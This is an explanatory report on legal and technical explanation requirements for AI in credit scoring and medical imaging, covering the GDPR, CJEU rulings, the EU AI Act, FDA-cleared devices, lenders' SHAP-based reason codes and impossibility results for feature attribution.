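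The rule for lenders is stricter but may be harder to enforce. A radiologist can at least compare a heat map with the scan, but an applicant who is refused credit sees a few short phrases and has no access to the model, so they can't tell whether a different factor mattered more. An examiner could demand access, but the two approved methods were designed for scorecards, and there is no official test of whether an explanation of a more complex model is accurate.

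## What European law requires

In the European Union, a person who is denied a loan or a phone contract because of an automated credit score has a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. A patient whose scan is processed by an AI product generally has no comparable right. The 2024 AI Act adds duties for companies that make or use certain AI systems, but most of the duties relevant to explanations will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

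### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

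Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among its safeguards, but Article 22 itself does not mention one. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions the article covers. Courts use recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no rights of their own. The nearest binding provision is Article 15(1)(h), which applies when somebody asks an organisation what data it holds on them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

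Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that these provisions do not entitle anyone to the reasons for an individual decision. Legislators had considered adding an explanation to the binding safeguards but left it in the recital. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15(1)(h) as covering only how a system works in general, which an organisation can describe before making any decision. On this view, a bank could comply by telling an applicant that its model considers income, card use and credit history.

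Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and should help them use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that a general description of a system can be neatly separated from an explanation of an individual decision, because someone who understood how the system worked could also work out how it had treated their own data.

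By the time the EU had negotiated the AI Act, opinion had shifted towards the second view, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Its evidence includes an opinion from an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that Article 15(1)(h) covered both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result". The CJEU then ruled in two cases about credit scores.

### When a score counts as a decision

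The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ credit because of her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. According to the law firm William Fry, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

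If SCHUFA was right about that, OQ had little protection, because the agency would not have to tell her about its logic, and the lender would have to but would not have the information. The CJEU had to decide whether producing a score could itself be a decision, which was its first chance to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

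The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people don't invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided an exemption, as the law firm Michalsons describes.

A lender therefore can't avoid the GDPR just by having an employee approve decisions that follow the agency's score. The ruling's implications for medicine are less clear. A radiologist who examines the scan and reaches a conclusion has made a human decision, even with a heat map on the screen. One could argue that a doctor who almost always follows a risk score "draws strongly" on it, but the CJEU case concerned a credit agency and a contract.

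### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much an agency has to explain, a question that, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox points out, SCHUFA had left open. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

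It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. But there were clear signs that the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result.

An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

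The CJEU did not go that far, but it held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Even when the calculation is complex, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

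The judges said an organisation can't just hand over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. They also required the agency to explain how it had reached the "actual" assessment, if that differed from the one it had sent her.

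The CJEU ruled that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that people generally have no right of access where it would compromise a trade secret.

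The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, much as the US rule on accurate reasons does. The Vienna court had warned that any organisation could give people incorrect information if they could not verify what they were told. But the CJEU did not give CK a right to the means of checking whether an explanation is faithful. It confirmed only that people may check their own personal data. Courts and data protection authorities will probably do most of the checking of explanations, and the authorities can demand any information they need for their tasks.

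### Would a list of Shapley values be enough?

In the invented loan example, the applicant scored 604 against a cut-off of 640. Suppose the applicant asks for an explanation, and the lender replies with three SHAP values: −50 for card use, −32 for credit history and +6 for income. This reply is neither a formula nor an account of every step, the two answers that the CJEU rejected. It also shows which data the model used, if the lender lists every factor and not just the largest few.

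By itself, though, the list is probably too cryptic, because the applicant can't tell that −50 is a comparison with the average applicant. The lender would have to explain this in plain language.

The list also lacks the information that the CJEU thought could be enough. The lender's model deducts one point for each percentage point of card limits in use, and the applicant fell 36 points short while using 80%. So the lender could write that the application would have passed if card use had been 44% or lower and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant can't work out this figure from the −50 without knowing the average card use and that the model is linear.

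For more complex models, the list can be misleading. Suppose another model adds 40 points only for applicants who have both low card use and a long credit history, and we compare an applicant who has neither with somebody who has both. The Shapley calculation splits the missing 40 points equally, giving −20 to each factor. If the applicant is 20 points short, they would conclude that fixing either factor would be enough, but fixing only one would gain nothing.

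| Card use | Credit history | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short | 0 |
| Low | Short | 0 |
| High | Long | 0 |
| Low | Long | 40 |

Another advantage of a statement about what would have changed the result is that anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again with the altered entry. But the lender can choose which change to mention. In the first example, the applicant would also have passed with 12 years of credit history or an income of $76,000. The CJEU also requires that applicants be told which factors the model used, and a letter that mentioned only card use would leave out the other two.

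The judges offered this kind of statement only as one option, so a national court might well accept SHAP values with a clear explanation of what they mean. The lender would still need to show that the values describe its model correctly. The safest reply would probably name all the data used, say which factors mattered most and whom the applicant was compared with, and give one or two changes that would have reversed the refusal.

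### Interpretation and oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as credit assessment (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under a product safety law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. Articles 13 and 14 apply to both groups.

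The official text of *Article 13*, on the European Commission's website, requires companies that develop the systems (providers) to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers), such as banks or hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output.

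The words "where applicable" suggest that if a product has no explanation function, its maker has nothing to describe under that heading. The maker of a pneumonia classifier could argue that doctors can interpret its score if they know how often it is right, on which patients, and when it tends to fail. The argument seems reasonable, and if regulators accept it, Article 13 does not require heat maps.

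If the maker includes a heat map, Article 13 may matter more, because it requires the information in the instructions to be correct. If the manual tells doctors that the red areas show what the network used, and the network used something else, the manual is incorrect. The guidance available to developers discusses this only briefly. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering practices for Article 13, states that explainability techniques "directly provide information relevant to explain the system's output". This is true only if the technique is faithful to the model it is used on.

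Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available "interpretation tools and methods"
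- disregard or override the output, or stop the system.

A heat map is an obvious candidate for an interpretation tool, but a convincing one may also increase automation bias. Article 14 does not specify what a provider should do if a tool helps doctors interpret some outputs but makes them trust wrong ones more. Finding out whether a particular map has this effect would take an experiment with doctors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

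### Explanations of individual decisions

Articles 13 and 14 help the organisation that uses the system. Article 86 helps the person affected when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

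Article 86 therefore covers credit scoring but not medical devices that are high-risk only as products. A patient can't use it to ask why a classifier flagged their X-ray. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, some of which may also be medical devices. Excluding other medical software is hard to justify by the stakes, because a missed cancer can do more harm than a refused loan. Perhaps the legislators assumed that a doctor would explain the diagnosis, but the doctor may not know why the software gave its result.

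Even for credit, Article 86 may add less than it seems. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc questioned its added value if the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The GDPR rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while a recital to the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. SCHUFA narrowed this difference, because a lender that relies mainly on an agency's score presumably also meets the SCHUFA test of drawing strongly on it. Article 86 most clearly adds protection when a bank scores applicants with its own model and leaves the final decision to a loan officer.

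It is unclear what the bank must then disclose. It could explain that the model gave 604 points, the cut-off was 640, and the officer saw no reason to depart from the result. This would describe the model's role accurately and arguably give the main elements of the decision, but the applicant would still not know why the score was 604. A court could read Article 86 in light of Dun & Bradstreet and require a fuller explanation.

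### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the timetable for the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were not ready.

| | Credit scoring | Medical devices that are high-risk as products |
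|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, new date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply, unless Annex III also lists the use |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which sits in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still gives its date as 2 August 2026. The article refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Between those dates, a refused borrower could argue that the existing list is enough for Article 86 to apply, and a bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

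The bank could also argue that a model it already uses falls outside Article 86 until it redesigns the model. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. In the meantime, the GDPR is the more dependable basis for a request.

The same transitional rule could keep older heat maps in use for years. A company that sells the first unit of an imaging product before August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting Articles 13 and 14, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

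### Medical devices under two sets of rules

Like the US device rules, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 emphasises safety and performance. Makers of software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Such software is high-risk under the AI Act because it needs this outside assessment. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of Article 86.

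During the negotiations on the Omnibus, members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper by Health Action International, warned that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, a reply by the industry association MedTech Europe, argued that makers of cancer detection software already have to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor their products after sale, so a separate procedure for the AI would add cost without making patients safer.

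MedTech Europe's objection to duplicated performance tests is reasonable. Its argument is weaker for explanations, because a clinically valid product can still display an unfaithful heat map, and checking the interpretation tools would not repeat any test of the diagnosis.

The Council, which represents the member states, prevailed, and devices stayed in Section A. Only machinery moved, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Device makers will therefore have to satisfy both regulations, but they can combine much of the paperwork and follow the assessment procedure in the device rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit AI Act duties on the grounds that product law already gives equivalent protection. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 13 and 14.

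In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules to make them the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. If the revision passes in time, Articles 13 and 14 might never apply directly to most medical devices.

### No named method and no measure of faithfulness

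The GDPR articles and Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act do not name an explanation method or set a measure of faithfulness. Article 13 requires providers to report the system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but has no similar requirement for the explanation. A company could report an AUC of 0.93 for its classifier and give no figure for the faithfulness of the heat map shown beside it.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could fill this gap for the AI Act. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes their delay as central to the negotiations on the Omnibus. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the articles on transparency and oversight. The draft guidelines it published in May 2026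 instead address which systems count as high-risk.

There are good reasons not to write a particular method into legislation. The best method can depend on the network, as with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and a method that suits today's models may not suit later ones. A standard could instead require providers to test their chosen method on their own model and publish the results. Until a standard requires this, providers can choose both the method and the test, or skip the test, and a regulator who suspects that a heat map is wrong has no official threshold to judge it against.

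## What cleared devices display and how lenders produce reasons

Most of the AI products that the FDA cleared for reading medical images between 2016 and late 2023 do not explain their results to the doctor. Most of the rest only show where the suspected problem is. US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and those that use machine learning often take the reasons from Shapley values. After the model scores an applicant, the lender makes several choices that can change which reasons appear in the refusal letter.

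### A survey of products that read scans

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the public summaries of deep learning products that help doctors interpret medical images. They found that FDA had cleared 104 products between January 2016 and October 2023, some more than once, for a total of 140 clearances.

Triage products made up 59% of the total. They flag suspicious scans so that a doctor reads them sooner, but do not mark the image. Another 19% were detection products, which mark suspected lesions. The rest give a score or category to help with diagnosis, combine detection with diagnosis or, in one application, interpret the scan without a doctor. The mix depends heavily on the disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage products, while the 14 for breast cancer included every type except autonomous interpretation.

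McNamara and her colleagues also recorded what kind of explanation, if any, each product offered. Offering none was most common, largely because so many of the products were for triage. Localisation, which shows the doctor where the finding is, was the next most common. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, such as its size, and one showed similar cases from the training data. No product showed how the image would have to change to produce a different result.

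The survey groups products by what appears on the screen, so its localisation figure counts boxes and heat maps together. That is reasonable for a study of how doctors interact with software, but trained boxes and post hoc heat maps need different tests. About 61 of the 104 products were for triage, so at most about 43 could have offered localisation. The number with saliency maps was presumably smaller, but nobody can work it out from the published categories.

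The survey also left out general image-processing software and products based only on older kinds of machine learning, and it stops in October 2023.

### What manufacturers tested

With each clearance, the FDA publishes a summary written by the manufacturer. A few of these summaries show how differently the marks on a scan can work.

Lung-CAD, which the FDA cleared for chest X-rays (FDA, 2023), is trained to draw boxes around areas of hyperinflation, where the lungs hold too much air. Its maker, Imagen, chose sensible tests for that task. It first tested the software alone on 5,000 X-rays, reporting an AUC of 0.964, and measured how many of the affected areas the boxes found and how many false boxes appeared per image. Doctors then read 244 cases with and without the software, at least 28 days apart, and their AUC was 0.063 higher with it.

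ChestView US, a chest X-ray product that FDA (2025) cleared, marks a finding with a solid box when the algorithm's confidence is high and a dotted box when it is lower. A doctor can use this to decide how much weight to give the box, but the outline does not show what in the image led to that confidence. Its maker, Gleamer, tested the software alone on 3,884 cases and reported AUCs between 0.922 and 0.973 for the four types of finding.

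A coloured map can also be an output the model was trained to produce. Avenda Health's prostate software, cleared in 2022, uses MRI scans, biopsy results and other clinical data to give each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in the prostate a probability of containing significant cancer. The doctor then picks a threshold to set the lesion's boundary. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA's device records, reports that Avenda checked the lesion outlines against whole-mount pathology, in which pathologists examine complete slices of the removed organ. In a study with doctors, outlines drawn with the software had a sensitivity of 97.4% for significant cancer, compared with 38.2% for standard practice.

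Avenda's map predicts where the cancer is, so pathology can show whether it is right, although on screen it could easily be mistaken for a saliency map.

Lunit INSIGHT MMG is harder to classify. The FDA cleared its latest version in April 2026 (FDA, 2026). The device marks suspicious areas of a mammogram with a colour or greyscale heat map and scores each breast for the likelihood of cancer. Doctors are supposed to read the mammogram themselves before looking at the result.

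Lunit tested this version without doctors on 2,412 mammograms from 28 American facilities, and the AUC was 0.910. Stricter figures that take location into account were 0.817 when Lunit judged location by overlap and 0.873 when it used the location of the maximum. Radiologists, who could consult pathology reports, had marked where the cancers were. Lunit therefore tested how well the map agreed with experts, but not whether it matched the model's reasons.

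Whether this matters depends on how the software produces the map, which Lunit does not explain in the summary. Lunit measured the map's accuracy if it is a trained output, or its plausibility if it is an attribution. According to Innolitics' record of an earlier version from 2021, the software gave each lesion a score from 1 to 100 and used the highest as the score for the breast. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the map is more like a set of predictions than a separate explanation of the score. Even if it is, the map would show where the software detects possible cancer, not which features of the tissue led to that result.

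The summaries can be hard to interpret even on accuracy. Lunit's stated goal was a 95% confidence interval for the AUC with a lower end above 0.903. It reported an interval of 0.896 to 0.925 and said it had met this goal, without explaining the mismatch.

The regulations give manufacturers little reason to say how they compute a map. Lung-CAD and ChestView US fall into a class of products that mark, highlight "or in any other manner" direct a doctor's attention to parts of an image. The definition depends on what the mark does for the doctor, so a box the software was trained to draw and a saliency map both qualify. The rules for diagnostic software like Avenda's require manufacturers to describe their algorithms, test them without doctors and show that doctors perform better with them. They do not require manufacturers to test whether a display matches what the algorithm used. FDA's 2022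 guidance on certain detection products has a section on how the software performs alone and one on clinical performance, but none on explanations.

Part of the reason may be that regulators have no established test to ask for. Lago and colleagues, writing from within the FDA, say there is a lack of techniques for assessing the quality of explanations.

### A sepsis score with Shapley values

One authorised product definitely displays attributions, although it does not read scans. In April 2024, the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore through its De Novo procedure, a route for devices with no suitable predecessor (FDA, 2024). The software estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. A model made of 1,000 decision trees turns up to 22 inputs, such as heart rate and blood test results, into a score from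 0 to 100.

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the decision summary, which describes the software's explanation in unusual detail. The software calculates a SHAP value for each input, using the average score in the training data as the base value. The screen lists inputs under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" or "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis". The sample screen shows a patient with a score of 92. It lists seven parameters as increasing risk, including a breathing rate of 63 per minute and low blood pressure, and four as decreasing it.

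One of those four is a white blood cell count of 11.5, which is slightly above the usual range. This looks odd because doctors associate a raised count with infection. The base value may explain it, since the developer, Prenosis, trained the model on patients whose doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Among people that ill, a count of 11.5 may be unremarkable or even reassuring. A doctor who didn't know about the comparison could take the list to mean that a raised count protects against sepsis.

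When a patient is missing an input, such as an albumin result, the software estimates it from the others and uses the estimate in the score. The sample screen lists albumin only as unavailable, so the doctor can't see whether the estimate raised or lowered the score.

The software estimates the SHAP values from 100 rounds of random sampling, using a fixed seed so that it makes the same random draws every time. Innolitics lists the reproducibility of the SHAP values among the criteria that the product had to meet. The fixed seed makes the simplest version of this stability test easy to pass, because the same software will give the same answer for the same patient. Passing it does not show how close the estimates are to the exact values. The other listed criteria cover input errors, missing values and the behaviour of the risk score, and none of them tests whether the SHAP values describe the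 model correctly.

The sepsis software's display shows which parameters moved the score up or down from an average, but a doctor could not reconstruct the calculation from it. CLP Magazine's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization* overstates this by saying the display reveals how the software used each parameter to calculate the score.

### From a credit score to a list of reasons

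Lenders rarely describe publicly how they choose the reasons in their notices. One detailed account is the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) by FinRegLab, a non-profit research group. FinRegLab wrote it after discussions with banks in a working group under a programme of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. It reflects the experience of large banks that build their own models. It describes what "many" or "some" lenders do without giving numbers, because it is not a survey. The banks do not necessarily endorse every practice in it.

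The process usually goes like this:

1. The model scores the applicant, and the lender refuses the application because the score is too low.
2. An attribution method divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference group among the model's features.
3. The lender adds up the contributions of related features, such as several measures of late payment.
4. It ranks the groups and selects the top four or five. Each has a reason code, which stands for a prepared phrase.
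5. The notice gives the applicant these phrases.

The attribution method usually depends on the model. For models made of many decision trees, lenders often use a version of SHAP designed for trees. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients. Some have begun using Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but treat similar or correlated features as coalitions. Other lenders restrict their models so tightly that they consider them interpretable without a post hoc method.

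FinRegLab firmly rejects one early shortcut, in which a lender trained a simple linear model to imitate the complex one and then explained the simple model instead. This appealed to lenders because familiar tools worked on the simple model, but the resulting reasons described a model that had not made the decision.

### The choice of reference group

By default, many SHAP programs compare each applicant with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. According to FinRegLab, many lenders instead compare the applicant with approved applicants, because the notice is supposed to explain why this person was refused. Some use everyone who applied. Others use the highest score the model can give, so that they don't have to change the comparison whenever the cut-off moves.

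An invented model with three factors illustrates the effect. It multiplies the share of payments made on time by 100, subtracts 50 times the share of card limits in use, and adds 4 points for each year of credit history. An applicant who made 80% of payments on time, uses 60% of their limits and has 2 years of history scores 58.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, narrowly approved applicants | Contribution |
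|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on time | 0.80 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.95 | −15 |
| Card limits in use | 0.60 | 0.50 | −5 | 0.25 | −17.5 |
| Years of history | 2 | 9 | −28 | 4 | −8 |
| Total | | | −43 | | −40.5 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the short history is by far the biggest problem and card use is the smallest, but when the comparison is with narrowly approved applicants, card use is the biggest and history the smallest. As in the earlier loan example, both lists are faithful to the model, so testing the model more thoroughly would not show that either is wrong.

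Comparing the applicant with the maximum score gives a third list. Suppose the model counts no more than 20 years of history, so the best possible applicant has 20 years, perfect payments and no card use. The contributions are then −20 for payments, −30 for card use and −72 for history. History again ranks first, but card use now ranks above payments. This method favours factors that can earn the most points. Since few people have 20 years of credit history, a lender using this method might give many applicants much the same main reason. The commentary on Regulation B names the two comparisons in the table but not this one, so the lender would have to rely on the part of the commentary that allows other methods.

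### Grouping the features

A lender whose model uses three factors can list them all. A machine learning model may have hundreds of features, many of which measure nearly the same thing, so how the lender groups them can determine what the applicant learns.

FinRegLab illustrates this with an applicant who has fallen behind on several cards. Four features measure late payments on bank cards and store cards over the last 30 and 90 days. Their Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, where a higher value means a greater risk of default. Four other features have values of 0.1 each: two measures of card use, total unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy. If the lender listed the top four features, all the reasons would be about late payments. Combining related features would give a much more informative list: late payments (0.7), card use (0.2), unsecured debt (0.1) and bankruptcy (0.1).

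A different but equally reasonable grouping would change the list. Suppose the lender thinks applicants should know which type of card caused the problem. Late payments on bank cards and late payments on store cards would then each total 0.35 and take the first two places, with card use third. Unsecured debts and the bankruptcy would tie for fourth, and because the list has only four places, the applicant would not be told about one of them.

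Shapley values can be added together because their sum still has a clear meaning, which FinRegLab notes may not be true of other methods. But the sums can mislead. A group of ten minor features worth 0.03 each would outrank a single feature worth 0.2. Contributions within a group can also cancel out. If one measure of card use adds 0.2 to the risk and another subtracts 0.15, the group's total is only 0.05, and the group may drop off the list even though one of its features counted heavily against the applicant.

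FinRegLab warns that grouping features carelessly can hide how the model works. It advises lenders not to combine features just because they are correlated, and to assign each feature to only one reason, with very rare exceptions. Banks disagree about how much detail the law requires and how much applicants can use.

### Finding the right words

A correct attribution can still lead a lender to give a false reason. Models often learn that people who use very little of their available credit are riskier than those who use a moderate amount. For an applicant who uses very little, "credit use" may be a correct reason, but "credit use too high" is false and would encourage them to use even less, when using somewhat more would improve their score.

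The lender could leave out the direction, as the rules allow, but the notice would then be of little help. It could instead plot how the predicted risk changes with each feature and write separate phrases for high and low values, but it would then have to check carefully that every applicant receives the right one. Or it could restrict the model so that higher card use can only increase the predicted risk. This keeps the phrase from giving the wrong direction, but FinRegLab points out that it can make the predictions worse if the original pattern was real.

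So the duty to explain can affect which model a lender builds. Some lenders also avoid features that combine several pieces of information, such as the ratio of debt to income. An applicant who reads "debt-to-income ratio too high" can't tell whether the lender has the wrong figure for their debts or their income, and the two figures may come from different sources.

Few lenders seem to find out whether applicants understand the result. FinRegLab describes testing the wording with customers as relatively rare.

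### Testing the reasons

FinRegLab suggests a way to check the whole process. The lender takes a refused applicant and one of the reasons on their notice, such as late payments. It replaces the values behind that reason with those of an applicant picked at random from the best ones, and runs the model again. The score should improve and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this for the other reasons, with several good applicants and a large sample of refused ones. It also tests reasons that were not on the list, to see whether changing the values behind any of them would have improved the score more.

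In the example of the applicant with late payments, the new list leaves them out. Card use moves to the top at 0.23, followed by unsecured debts at 0.12 and the bankruptcy at 0.11.

It makes sense to replace related features together, because changing only one could create an impossible applicant who paid late in the last 30 days but not in the last 90. Replacing them together can still produce an unlikely applicant. The one in FinRegLab's example has used up their card limits and recently gone bankrupt, yet has no late payments. The model may have been trained on very few people like that, so its score for them may be unreliable.

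FinRegLab accepts that the test does not provide a perfect standard of truth. A less obvious weakness is that the test uses its own reference group, the best applicants. Suppose the lender with the three-factor model compares applicants with those it narrowly approved and can give only one reason. For the refused applicant, it would name card use. Now suppose the best applicants have perfect payments, 5% card use and 20 years of history. Replacing the refused applicant's card use with theirs adds 27.5 points, but replacing the length of history adds 72. Under the test, the lender would appear to have picked the wrong reason, although card use was correct for the comparison it had chosen. To test the attribution separately from the choice of group, the lender would have to take the replacement values from its own reference group.

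### What examiners found

Bank examiners can see lenders' models and procedures, which outsiders can't. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on examinations of auto lenders. Some of the lenders' credit scoring models used more than a thousand variables, including many not traditionally used in lending. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected the reasons, and had not validated that their procedures produced accurate results.

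The examiners told the companies to test and validate their methods. The companies then updated their policies and sent in reports on their validation work. The examiners were still reviewing those reports when the CFPB published its findings.

This is good evidence that at least one lender used a complex model without checking its explanations. The CFPB refers to companies in the plural even where a finding may concern only one, to protect their identities. The CFPB does not report comparing the notices with the models, so this isn't evidence that the reasons were wrong. It also doesn't show how common the problem is. The CFPB does not name the attribution methods or reference groups the lenders used.

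The CFPB's findings are less reassuring than FinRegLab's report that lenders frequently validate their methods to rank and group features. The two accounts could both be accurate, because FinRegLab worked with large banks that had volunteered to discuss their practices, while the CFPB examined car lenders, and the publications were more than a year apart. The CFPB based its demand for validation partly on the 2022 circular about complex algorithms, which it withdrew four months after publishing these findings.

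The notices reveal very little because they leave out the attribution method, the reference group and the rules for grouping features. If two lenders used the three-factor model and refused the same person, one could list the short credit history first and the other card use. Anyone who compared the letters would probably conclude, wrongly, that the lenders had used different models.

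## What can be proved about attribution methods

An applicant can also receive identical reasons under two models, even if a change that would help them under one would hurt them under the other. Researchers have proved that this can happen with a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, unless the model's complexity is limited. The proofs concern the worst case, so they do not show how often attributions mislead people in practice.

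### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model's output responds to a change in a feature, if the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks are easily rich enough. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP have both properties.

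An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises with a slope of 2 to reach 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2.

| x | 0 (baseline) | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 (input) | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both outputs go from 0 to 1 and x is the only feature, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising x a little increases Model A's output and reduces Model B's.

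Suppose someone uses a rule, possibly a random one, to decide from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with x near the input. Since the attribution is 1 for both models, the rule gives the answer "rises" with the same probability p for both. It is therefore right about Model A with probability p and about Model B with probability 1 − p. These success rates add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Similarly, in the general theorem, a rule's success rate on the least favourable rising model and its success rate on the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1.

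The argument carries over to many features. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's SHAP value is its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline group. Neither number depends on the slope near the input. A flexible model can therefore have any slope there and keep the same SHAP value by adjusting the function elsewhere, provided that some of the baseline group lies away from the input.

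The danger for a borrower is treating a lender's reason as advice. Suppose an applicant uses 60% of their card limits, the lender compares them with somebody who uses 20%, and the attribution for card use is −40 points. Three invented models that differ only in how they score card use all produce that figure. The table shows the points each model adds or deducts for card use, relative to the person who uses 20%.

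| Card use | 60% (now) | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% (comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | −40 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Model with a dip | −40 | −60 | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| Model with a plateau | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 | 0 |

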